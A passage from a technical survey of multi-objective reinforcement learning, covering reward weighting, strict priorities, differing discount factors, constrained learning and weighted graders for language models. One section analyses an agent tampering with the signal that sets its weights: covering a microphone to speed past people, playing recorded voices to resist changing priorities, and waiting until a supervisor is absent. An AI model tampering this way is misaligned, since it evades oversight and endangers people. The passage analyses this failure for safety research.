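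A weighted sum can also imitate strict priority more easily when the environment is known. Suppose that in one town, a delivery robot can take a short route that earns 10 more points than the long one but raises the chance of a crash by 0.001. Any crash penalty above 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 makes the robot take the long route. If the short route in another town raises the chance of a crash by only 0.0001, the penalty must exceed 100,000. A designer who knows the town can choose a large enough penalty, but no single penalty is large enough for every possible town.

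A constant weighting can also fail when a designer would accept any of several policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied such tasks in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), and Skalse and Abate give the example "always go in the same direction". Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn left at both or right at both. Its reward at each junction depends only on the junction and the turn. The returns for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because both pairs contain the same four rewards. The two consistent policies therefore can't both beat the two inconsistent ones. If the robot's state includes its first turn, the designer can reward it for repeating that turn.

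Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms for checking whether a Markov reward can express a task in a known environment. The algorithms construct such a reward if one exists and otherwise report that none does.

Other goals, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. The list changes with the environment, so no single reward function expresses the goal in every environment.

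### Strict priorities as safety rules

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines strict priority as a way to put safety first. Suppose any chance of a crash, however small, is worse than a late delivery. Then no gamble between an on-time delivery and a crash is exactly as good as a late delivery, whatever the odds. This preference violates the continuity axiom but none of the other three. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences that obey those three correspond to a list of utilities, compared in order until two entries differ.

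Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if one kind of outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option, and if preferences among the safe options satisfy continuity. The first number is the probability that the agent stays safe, and the second is its expected reward given that it stays safe.

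Strict priority keeps some useful properties of ordinary reinforcement learning. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem with discounting, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. A floor on one return doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. The best plan in the table above was randomized, and in general the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

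The difference comes from independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a floor breaks independence as well as continuity, and the mine is another example. With a floor of 3 on copper, the owner prefers (3, 7) to (0, 10), because only the first reaches the floor. Suppose the owner replaces half the expeditions in each plan with trips to the copper site. The plans become (6.5, 3.5) and (5, 5). Both reach the floor and the second has more zinc, so the owner now prefers the second, although both plans changed in the same way.

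The weakness of strict priority is that the second objective counts only when the first is exactly tied. If one route is safer by one chance in a billion, the robot takes it even if it adds ten hours to the trip. Even when two routes are equally safe, a learning agent's estimates of their safety will almost always differ slightly, so random errors could decide the route. Some algorithms allow a small loss on the first objective, called slack, but the priority is then no longer strict. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

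### Objectives with different discount factors

A plain sum can go wrong even when each objective is reasonable by itself. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

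| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts working and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

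Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. The next day, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so it prefers to play. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its ranking of the same plans changes from one day to the next.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If objectives can have different discount factors and each one matters, no way of combining them obeys the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency all at once. The core of the proof is to compare two ways of writing the value of an action followed by a plan. Let V₁ and V₂ be the objectives' values for the plan, R₁ and R₂ their rewards for the action, and R and γ the overall reward and discount factor. Up to constants, Harsanyi's theorem gives the left side below, and dynamic consistency gives the right:

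w₁(R₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(R₂ + γ₂V₂) = R + γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

This must hold for every plan, so the coefficients of V₁ must match, and so must those of V₂. Therefore w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. Since neither weight is zero, both objectives must have the discount factor γ.

If the weights on the right of the equation can differ from those on the left, the two sides match when each objective's weight shrinks in proportion to its own discount factor. With starting weights of 1, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values the agent gave them the day before, so it starts working as planned. These weights depend on the history, but the agent only needs to store one extra number per objective, updated at each step. Adding these numbers to the state makes the overall reward Markov again.

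The drawback is that the agent follows its first-day preferences on every later day. After ten days, play's weight relative to work's has fallen to (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.003, and a day of play would have to be more than 200 times as rewarding to be worth choosing. This is awkward if the agent serves people whose priorities change, or later generations who had no say at the start.

Pitis therefore proposes mixing some of the current weights into the old ones at each step. In one test, a person gradually comes to value a day of play every ten days. An agent that always uses the current weights plays for the first five days, and its plan is worth 2.635 by the person's preferences on the first day. An agent that keeps 90 per cent of the old weights at each step plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Its plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200, and it still adapts to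 the new preferences. However, this agent is only approximately consistent over time, and someone has to choose how quickly the old weights fade.

A simpler solution is to give every objective the same discount factor, but people may look further ahead in some tasks than in others, as Zhang and colleagues assumed in their walking study.

### The dispute over a single reward

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its abilities. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. In their view, methods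 for several objectives solve special cases of the general problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, since it is a reward vector with one entry. They pointed out that linear weights can't select some trade-offs and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They also argued from biology, where pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait, and the brain's value signals for food and water change with hunger and thirst.

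The biological argument is weaker than the mathematical ones. As the previous section showed, a single Markov reward can still express priorities that change with the state, as long as the state includes the body's needs.

Bowling and colleagues identified which goals the reward hypothesis covers. An agent whose preferences obey the four expected-utility axioms can use a single reward equal to the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom. Putting the same event before two futures may weaken the agent's preference between them by a factor that depends only on the event, but can't reverse that preference. They prove that a goal has a single Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from event to event, if and only if it obeys all five axioms.

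The work-and-play agent breaks the fifth axiom. It values playing once and then working at 3.20 and always working at 3.00, so it prefers the first plan. Adding a day of play before both plans changes their values to 3.18 and 3.20, so the agent then prefers the second.

The axioms separate goals that need only more memory from goals that no single reward can express.

| Goal | Axiom it breaks | Does adding the history to the state help? |
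|---|---|---|
| Different discount factors for different objectives | Fifth | Yes |
| Turning the same way at both junctions | Fifth | Yes |
| A risk-averse utility of the total reward | Fifth | Yes |
| Strict priority | Continuity | No |
| Highest worst-case average return | Independence | No |
| Floor on an average return | Independence and continuity | No |

Attitudes to risk belong to the first group because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward on the original states can turn the return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities. Silver and colleagues' statement about risk is therefore correct only if the state records past rewards.

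For the second group, the disagreement is about which goals are reasonable. Strict priorities and floors are counterexamples to the reward hypothesis if they are sensible goals, but someone who thinks a rational agent must obey continuity and independence can reject them as mistakes and keep the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without taking a side. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of Skalse and Abate's work, presented the same kind of theorem as a disproof. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

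Vamplew and colleagues make practical arguments that don't depend on the axioms. They contend that separate rewards are easier to specify than one reward that captures everything, make bad decisions easier to diagnose, and let an agent adapt quickly when its users' priorities change. They propose that the agent learn policies for many trade-offs, that someone choose between them, and that people review the results and adjust the choice.

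Vamplew and colleagues also base their case on safety. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people and build a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Giving the agent more objectives doesn't prevent such an outcome if it sums them with constant weights, because enough pebbles can still outweigh any finite harm.

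### Making losses count for more than gains

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose limiting this kind of trade with a concave function, one whose graph gets flatter as the value rises. The agent applies it to each objective's value before adding the results. Each further gain then adds less to the total, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size.

The function f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ has this shape. Suppose an action gains 6 units of performance and loses 2 units of safety. With an equally weighted sum, the action scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. With the concave function, the gain is worth 1.00 and the loss −6.39, so the agent does nothing. It would still do nothing if the gain were a million, because no gain is worth more than 1. The agent does accept small losses. A gain of 2 and a loss of 0.5 are worth 0.86 and −0.65, so the total is slightly positive.

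Smith and colleagues compare the concave function with a threshold, where the agent first secures a set level of safety and then maximises performance. With a threshold, safety stops mattering once the agent reaches the set level, whereas a concave function always counts both objectives. In BreakableBottles, a test problem about avoiding side effects, they found that an agent using the concave function learned the task faster than one using a threshold. This evidence is encouraging but limited to one toy problem.

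Reward scales matter more here than in a weighted sum because adjusting the weight no longer undoes a change of scale. If a programmer multiplies the safety rewards by 10, a loss of 0.5, which scored −0.65, becomes a loss of 5, which scores −147. Dividing the weight by 10 only brings that to −14.7. The designer also has to choose a zero point for each objective, which determines what counts as a loss. Smith and colleagues list the choice of scales and the choice of zero points as open problems.

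Smith and colleagues also warn of decision paralysis. With the function above, a loss of 0.7 on one objective outweighs any possible gain on another. If an agent has dozens of objectives, nearly every useful action may cause a loss that large on one of them. They suggest that this could be a good time for the agent to ask a person for guidance. They worry, too, that more objectives could make an agent harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to switch some of them off.

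The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it applies the function to the total reward or to each reward separately. Suppose it loses 2 units of safety now and gains 2 back later, without discounting. The loss and gain cancel out if it transforms the total, giving 0, but transforming each reward separately gives −6.39 + 0.86 = −5.53. The second method is more cautious about temporary harm, though a contributor to the discussion of the proposal notes that it slows learning.

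Transforming each reward separately also gives an ordinary Markov reward, since the transformed rewards add up to one number for each state and action. Smith and colleagues instead transform the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. Their method is not equivalent to using a single reward, but like the Chebyshev rule applied to Q-values, it leaves out the rewards the agent has already received.

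Other non-linear goals need care of their own. To train an agent on its worst return, Skalse and Abate suggest a smooth version of the minimum that an algorithm can improve in small steps. It is a weighted average of the returns J₁, …, Jₖ in which low returns get much larger weights:

Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ)

A larger α brings the result closer to the true minimum. But with α = 1, returns of (1, 0) score 0.27 and returns of (3, 0) score only 0.14. Raising the first return from 1 to 3 lowers its weight so much that the weighted average falls, so an agent trained on this score could learn to do worse on one objective without doing better on the other.

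Goals that break independence can also make an agent abandon its own plans. The mine owner who wants the highest worst-case average tosses a coin to choose a site and gets copper. Going to the copper site now scores 0, while another toss scores 5, so the owner tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the expedition never leaves. As with work and play, the remedy is memory. The owner has to remember the first toss and follow it instead of judging the choice afresh.

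## Letting the weights change with the situation

A robot that compares only immediate rewards can work when its battery is full and charge when it is low, if its weight on work crosses 1/3 at the right moment. A user can change the weight by hand, a rule can compute it from the state, or the weight can rise while the agent falls short of a requirement. How much the agent has to relearn after the weight changes depends on what it has stored.

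### Reusing stored policies

As long as an agent keeps the same policy, new weights change only how the modules' Q-values add up.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, build on this. They describe each step by a list of features, such as food eaten or water drunk, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. An animal's hunger and thirst would set the weights. For each policy π, the agent learns ψᵢ, the expected discounted total of feature i. These totals are the policy's successor features, and they give its value under any weights:

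Q^π(s, a) = w₁ψ₁^π(s, a) + w₂ψ₂^π(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ^π(s, a)

If the features are the modules' rewards, the successor features are the modules' Q-values for that policy.

Suppose a truck driver picks a road and then a mine along it. She learned one policy when only copper had a price and another when only zinc did. Both metals now sell for 0.5 per tonne. The table gives the tonnes of copper and zinc in each load and what the load is worth at the new prices.

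| Road | Load under the copper policy | Load under the zinc policy | Best load available |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | (10, 0), worth 5 | (10, 0), worth 5 | (10, 0), worth 5 |
| North | (8, 0), worth 4 | (4, 8), worth 6 | (4, 8), worth 6 |
| East | (9, 0), worth 4.5 | (0, 9), worth 4.5 | (7, 7), worth 7 |

Under the copper policy, the driver takes the west road. Multiplying her load by the new prices gives the policy's new value, 5, without any new trips. She could now earn 7, but you can't tell this from the copper policy's values, because they are all calculated as if she will go on to pick the mine with the most copper.

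Adding the zinc policy narrows the gap. Barreto and colleagues' rule finds each action's highest re-weighted value under any stored policy, then picks the action for which that value is highest. The driver goes north and earns 6, on a trip she would not have made under either policy alone. She still misses the load worth 7, because she would not pick it up under either policy.

If the stored values are exact, Barreto and colleagues prove that the rule does at least as well as every stored policy. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most

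2 × (largest feature size) × (distance to the nearest stored weights) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, features of size 1 and stored weights 0.1 away, this limit is 2, in a problem where no return exceeds 10. The guarantee is loose, but it is a reason to store policies for weights far from those already covered.

In one test, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the rewards for three types of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, an agent using successor features earned more than twice the average return of one using an earlier method for reusing policies. The agent using the earlier method earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning.

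*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* applies the same model to people. In its experiment, an agent that considers every policy it experienced in training makes the same choices as one that plans from scratch. An agent that considers only the policies that were best in training makes different choices on new tasks, like the driver who goes north instead of east.

Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli had used a simpler form of reuse in 2005. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes how their agent stores its policy and value vector whenever the weights change, then picks the stored policy with the highest value under the new weights and continues learning from it. The driver would start with the copper policy, worth 5 against 4.5 for the zinc policy, and would still have to learn the better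 roads.

### Networks that take the weights as input

Abels and colleagues replace the collection of policies with one neural network that takes the state and the current weights as input and outputs a Q-value for each action and objective. A user can then change the weights without retraining, as long as the network generalises to the new ones.

Such a network is hard to train because it can forget how to act under reward weights that haven't been used recently. It learns from a memory of past experiences, which fills up with experiences gathered under recent weights. Abels and colleagues therefore train the network on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with randomly chosen earlier ones. They also add a second memory that keeps runs with widely differing returns.

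They tested this on Minecart, a game in which a cart mines two ores and burns fuel while the prices change. The table shows the average regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the agent's actual return.

| Agent | Prices jump every 50,000 steps | Prices drift continually |
|---|---|---|
| One network, weights not an input | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.255 | 0.718 |
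| Weights as input, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| Weights as input, trained on current and earlier weights | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| The same with the second memory | 0.180 | 0.219 |

Separate networks did worst under drifting prices because none of them trained long enough to produce accurate values. As a result, the agent kept old policies whose values it had overestimated and discarded better new ones. Training only on the current weights worked well under drift, but not when prices stayed the same for long periods, because the network had time to forget what it had learned for earlier weights.

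In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) use what the network has learned under one set of weights to improve its values for another. Suppose its estimated returns from the next state are (4, 4) under equal weights, but it has already found a route with returns of (7, 5) under weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary update for equal weights uses the first pair of returns, worth 4. Their update searches over other weights as well as actions, so it uses the second pair, worth 6. They prove that repeated updates converge to the best values for every set of weights. Their agent can also infer a user's hidden weights on a new task from the total reward alone, by searching for the weights whose policy earns the most.

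*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) identifies other reasons why these networks fail. The objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. If an action is 5 better than expected for one objective and 5 worse for another, equal weights give a combined signal of 0, and the network learns nothing from that action. A network can also learn to ignore the weights and settle on a safe average behaviour. Ambadkar and colleagues limit each objective's update separately before applying the weights, and penalise the network when its behaviour changes too little or too much for a given change in the weights.

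Another difficulty is that the best policy can change suddenly, as described in an earlier section, so the network has to behave very differently under almost identical weights. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) avoid this with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation. They prove that each set of positive weights then has one best vector of returns, which changes continuously with the weights.

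### Weights computed from the state

A gate is a component that computes the modules' weights from the current state. The GRACIAS arbitrator, for example, learns its gate from an overall reward. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, proposes a gate that needs no overall reward. Each module learns a decision value, which is the discounted total of the sizes of its coming rewards, ignoring their signs:

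Dᵢ(s) = E[|rᵢ,₁| + γ|rᵢ,₂| + γ²|rᵢ,₃| + …]

A module therefore gains influence when a large reward or penalty is near. The method rescales the decision values to between 0 and 1. It also rescales each module's Q-values in every state, so that the module's worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1. For each action, the agent multiplies each module's score by that module's decision value and by any priority the user has set, then adds the results across modules.

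In Tajmajer's example, a robot vacuum cleaner approaches a wall. The collision module scores left, straight and right at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the cleaning module scores them at 1, 0.5 and 0. The unweighted sums are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot goes straight and drives into the wall. If the scores are weighted by decision values of, say, 0.9 for collisions and 0.3 for cleaning, the sums become 0.3, 0.69 and 0.9, and the robot turns right.

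Tajmajer concludes that constant weights can't solve this problem, but a constant weight of 2 on collisions also makes the robot turn right, with sums of 1, 1.7 and 2. On an open floor, however, that weight may make the robot ignore dirt to avoid a distant wall, because the rescaling stretches the collision module's nearly equal Q-values to the full range from 0 to 1. The rescaling removes the information about how much the choice of action matters, and the decision values restore part of it.

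They restore only part because they measure how much reward is coming, whether or not the agent can affect it. If a robot is about to hit a wall whatever it does, it will give its collision module a large weight, even though that module can't help the robot choose an action.

The test results for decision values are mixed. Tajmajer trained robots with equal priorities for avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging, then changed the priorities. Under equal priorities, the total reward was lower with decision values (−75.9) than without them (−38.5). Tajmajer reports that decision values preserved performance better in seven of the nine other settings, comparing each system with its own score under equal priorities. However, decision values gave a higher total reward in only four of those nine settings.

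One of those wins must come from what the networks learned in training rather than from better weighting. When cleaning was the only active objective, the totals were −293 with decision values and −543 without. Multiplying a single module's scores by a positive number doesn't change which action scores highest.

### Weights that enforce a requirement

Designers sometimes know what level an objective has to reach but not what weight will achieve it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must maximise one average reward, V₀, while keeping another, V₁, at or above a level c. The standard approach combines the two in a Lagrangian:

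L = V₀ + λ(V₁ − c)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is called a Lagrange multiplier. Since λc doesn't depend on the policy, maximising L is the same as maximising the weighted reward r₀ + λr₁, where λ is the weight on r₁.

To find it, let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. A policy that meets the requirement has V₁ − c ≥ 0, so its L is at least V₀. This means d(λ) is never below the best V₀ possible within the requirement, and the λ that makes d(λ) smallest gives the tightest bound. The slope of d(λ) is V₁ − c for the policy that is best at that λ. Moving λ downhill in steps of size η gives

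λ ← max(0, λ − η(V₁ − c)).

The weight rises while the requirement is unmet and falls when the agent exceeds it.

The right weight depends on the environment. Take the earlier mine, where each site yields 10 tonnes of its metal and the owner wants as much zinc as possible with an average of at least 3 tonnes of copper per trip. If the owner goes to the copper site with probability p, then

L = 10(1 − p) + λ(10p − 3).

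This rises with p if λ is above 1 and falls if λ is below 1, so the right multiplier is 1. If the copper site yields only 5 tonnes, the last term becomes λ(5p − 3) and the right multiplier is 2. The requirement is the same, but the owner now gives up twice as much zinc for each tonne of copper. An owner who doesn't know the yields can't calculate the weight in advance.

Keeping the weight at 1 doesn't solve the original problem either, because every mixture of the two sites then scores the same. The solution is to keep updating the weight. With η = 0.1, a trip to the zinc site falls 3 tonnes short of the copper requirement and raises the weight by 0.3, while a trip to the copper site exceeds it by 7 tonnes and lowers the weight by 0.7. Starting from 0, four zinc trips bring the weight to 1.2. The owner then makes a copper trip, which lowers it to 0.5, and two more zinc trips bring it back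 to 1.1. Over time the rises and falls have to cancel out, which takes seven zinc trips for every three copper trips and gives an average of exactly 3 tonnes of copper per trip.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available moves at random achieves this. R₀ has a weight of 1, and the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on R₁ and R₂.

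| Multipliers | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ every other step |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy ties |

No constant weights single out a policy that meets both requirements, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the agent's state. They train one policy on many values of the multipliers, much like a network that takes weights as input. When the agent runs, it updates the multipliers after each period, and its behaviour changes with them. The multipliers track how far behind the agent is on each requirement.

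They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average V₀ falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met these requirements.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no single reward can express a floor on an average return, because the agent follows a different weighted reward in each period. It also can't stop updating the weights, since any one of its policies may break the requirements if used alone. Because the floor applies to an average, the agent can fall short for a while and make up for it later. Developers also use multipliers of this kind in constrained training of chatbots.

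### Learning while the weights move

If the weights and the policy are learned at the same time, each change to one alters the problem the other has to solve. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with a method that adjusts both in small steps. In the three-place task, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy didn't switch to staying in R₁ until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. The agent with multipliers in its state switched at once, because it had already learned what to do at each value.

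Changing weights can also damage the modules' values, because a Sarsa module learns its values from what the whole agent does. Suppose food worth 1 is two moves away, so a step towards it is worth 0.9 if the rabbit carries on and eats. If the wolf module has most of the weight for a long time, the rabbit keeps turning back and the food module's value for that step falls towards 0. When the rabbit becomes hungry and the weights change, the food module's values no longer favour moving towards the food.

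Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, propose that the brain avoids this problem. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the standard theory is that it signals the difference between expected and actual reward. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the learning it drives also penalises departures from a default policy. At each step, the quantity to maximise is

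r − τ D_KL(π, π_d),

where D_KL measures how far the action probabilities of the current policy π are from those of the default policy π_d, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Each type of reward has its own value function. The penalty replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smoother average that depends on π_d, not on what the agent currently does. The values for one juice therefore stay accurate while the animal pursues another.

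In their simulation, an agent in four rooms had three possible goals, and the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. The proposed method earned more total reward than modular Sarsa and the other methods they tested. When an earlier goal became the priority again, an agent using a successor representation, a forerunner of successor features, needed orders of magnitude more steps than the proposed method. That agent stored information about only its latest policy, so the result isn't evidence against keeping successor features for several policies.

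The proof that the separate values combine optimally applies to rewards joined by a weighted soft maximum, which is close to taking the largest reward when τ is small. It therefore suits an agent that can pursue any of several goals better than one that has to balance them. The simulation of changing priorities used a uniform default policy. In another simulation, a default policy that slowly followed the agent's habits protected learning during periods when actions had no reliable effect. But such habits could slow adaptation to new priorities, so the two benefits may conflict.

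### Misreading the situation

Suppose the work-or-charge robot again has a weight on work of 0.5 for a full battery and 0.2 for a low one, but its gauge is unreliable. If it thinks the battery is low with probability p, it could use the average weight:

0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.5 − 0.3p

This drops below 1/3 when p exceeds about 56 per cent, and the robot then charges. But averaging the weights accounts only for how likely each situation is, not for how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier example of a robot that planned ahead and counted only work, charging a full battery reduced its return from about 21.1 to 18.9, while working on a low one reduced it from 18.9 to 4. If the robot will know its true battery level after this step, it should charge whenever p is above about 12 per cent.

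Mahajan and Seymour simulate a mouse that meets a new object. The mouse has one set of values that treats the object as dangerous and another that treats it as neutral, and it weights them by its belief that it is in danger. Signs of threat appear with probability 0.9 near the object and 0.1 elsewhere. The mouse approaches, becomes alarmed and retreats, and its predicted threat is high mainly during the retreat, like dopamine activity recorded in real mice. When the researchers fix the belief at full danger, the predicted threat is high during the approach as well.

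### Ignoring or exploiting a coming change

Networks that take the weights as input usually choose actions as if the current weights will last. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent similarly learns the best policy for each value of the multipliers as if that value were permanent, so it doesn't account for the fact that missing a requirement now will raise a multiplier later.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, let the agent foresee this. They add a running total z of past violations to the state and keep the reward function fixed:

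r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Here z′ is the total after the action, and Φ is a penalty that is 0 for totals of 0 or less, then rises with the square of the total, and finally rises linearly. Suppose Φ(z) = z²/10 for totals from 0 to 10. A violation of 1 then adds 0.1 to the penalty if the agent's total is 0, but 0.9 if its total is 4. Over a whole run, the intermediate penalties cancel out, leaving only the penalty on the final total.

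Because the reward function never changes, the agent can learn with methods for ordinary problems. Yu and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient method in this setting was T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new guarantee is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and known rewards.

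Foresight also lets an agent exploit changes in its weights. Suppose a delivery robot's weights are 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety by day, and 0.8 and 0.2 at night. A risky shortcut earns 10 for speed and −10 for safety, while a safe route earns 5 and 0. By day, the shortcut scores −4 and the safe route 1.5. At night, the shortcut scores 6. If night is one step away and the discount factor is 0.9, that is worth 5.4 now, so a robot that expects the change waits for night and takes the shortcut. Waiting is sensible if the weights change because the streets are empty at night, but not if they change only because the supervisor is absent.

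### Influencing one's own weights

An agent may also be able to change the signal that sets its weights. Suppose the robot uses a microphone to detect people. When it hears voices, its weights are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for safety. When it hears none, they are 0.8 and 0.2. Driving fast earns (10, −5) per step and driving slowly earns (4, 0), so the combined rewards are as follows.

| Weights on speed and safety | Fast | Slow |
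|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (voices) | −2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (no voices) | 7 | 3.2 |

The robot has three steps left, and people are nearby throughout. If it leaves the microphone alone, it drives slowly and earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. It could instead cover the microphone in the first step, which earns nothing, and then drive fast for two steps under the other weights. If it scores each step by the weights in force at that step, this plan earns 14, so it covers the microphone and speeds past the people. The same incentive could lead an assistant to persuade its user to choose weights that are easier to score well on.

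One proposed remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by its current weights. The robot hears voices now, so it scores the two fast steps at −2 each. The plan to cover the microphone then totals −4, so the robot leaves the microphone uncovered.

The remedy causes a problem when the weights ought to change. Suppose the people leave after the first step. The robot should then drive fast, but driving fast scores worse than driving slowly under its present weights. It could therefore spend the first step setting up a recording of voices, so that its weights don't change and it keeps driving slowly.

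| Situation and plan | Scored by the weights at each step | Scored by the present weights |
|---|---|---|
| People stay: leave the microphone alone | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| People stay: cover the microphone | 14 | −4 |
| People leave: leave the microphone alone | 14.8 | −3.2 |
| People leave: play a recording of voices | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The robot tampers in the first situation if it scores by the weights at each step, and in the second if it scores by the present weights. Pitis's agent with history-dependent weights had a similar drawback, since it kept its early priorities after people's preferences had changed. An agent that resists correction may be the more serious problem for a user who wants to correct its weights.

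The robot could avoid both failures by setting the weights according to whether people are present, instead of what the microphone picks up. It would then gain nothing by covering the microphone or playing a recording. But it would need a model of the world that distinguishes people from the sound of people, and it would have to infer their presence from sensors that it can still interfere with. This approach is even harder to apply when the weights are supposed to follow a user's wishes, because the agent may be able to change those wishes.

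## Weighted rewards in training language models

Developers want a chatbot's answers to be accurate, helpful, harmless, well formatted and not too long. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt serves as the state and the answer as the action. The model writes answers, graders score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be a reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgements), a program that checks arithmetic or counts words, or another language model with written instructions. Each grader acts as a reward module, and developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum. They often subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model's word probabilities, to keep the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

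### One balance for every prompt

The right weights for combining graders' scores differ for a medical question, a joke and a dangerous request. Suppose one grader scores helpfulness and another harmlessness, both from 0 to 1. The table gives both scores for a bold and a cautious answer to each prompt, and the weights on helpfulness for which the better answer gets the higher weighted sum.

| Prompt | Bold answer | Cautious answer | Better answer | Weight on helpfulness |
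|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of this painkiller is safe? | The dose (0.9, 0.7) | "Ask a doctor" (0.2, 1.0) | Bold | Above 0.30 |
| Write a rude birthday joke for my friend | A rude joke (0.9, 0.4) | A bland greeting (0.4, 1.0) | Bold | Above 0.55 |
| How do I poison someone? | Partial instructions (0.8, 0.3) | A refusal (0.1, 1.0) | Cautious | Below 0.50 |

A constant weight of 0.4 works for the medical question and the dangerous request, but no constant weight works for all three prompts. As with the robot and its battery, a better module would also solve the problem. If the harmlessness grader gave the joke 0.6 instead of 0.4, any weight between 0.45 and 0.5 would work for all three.

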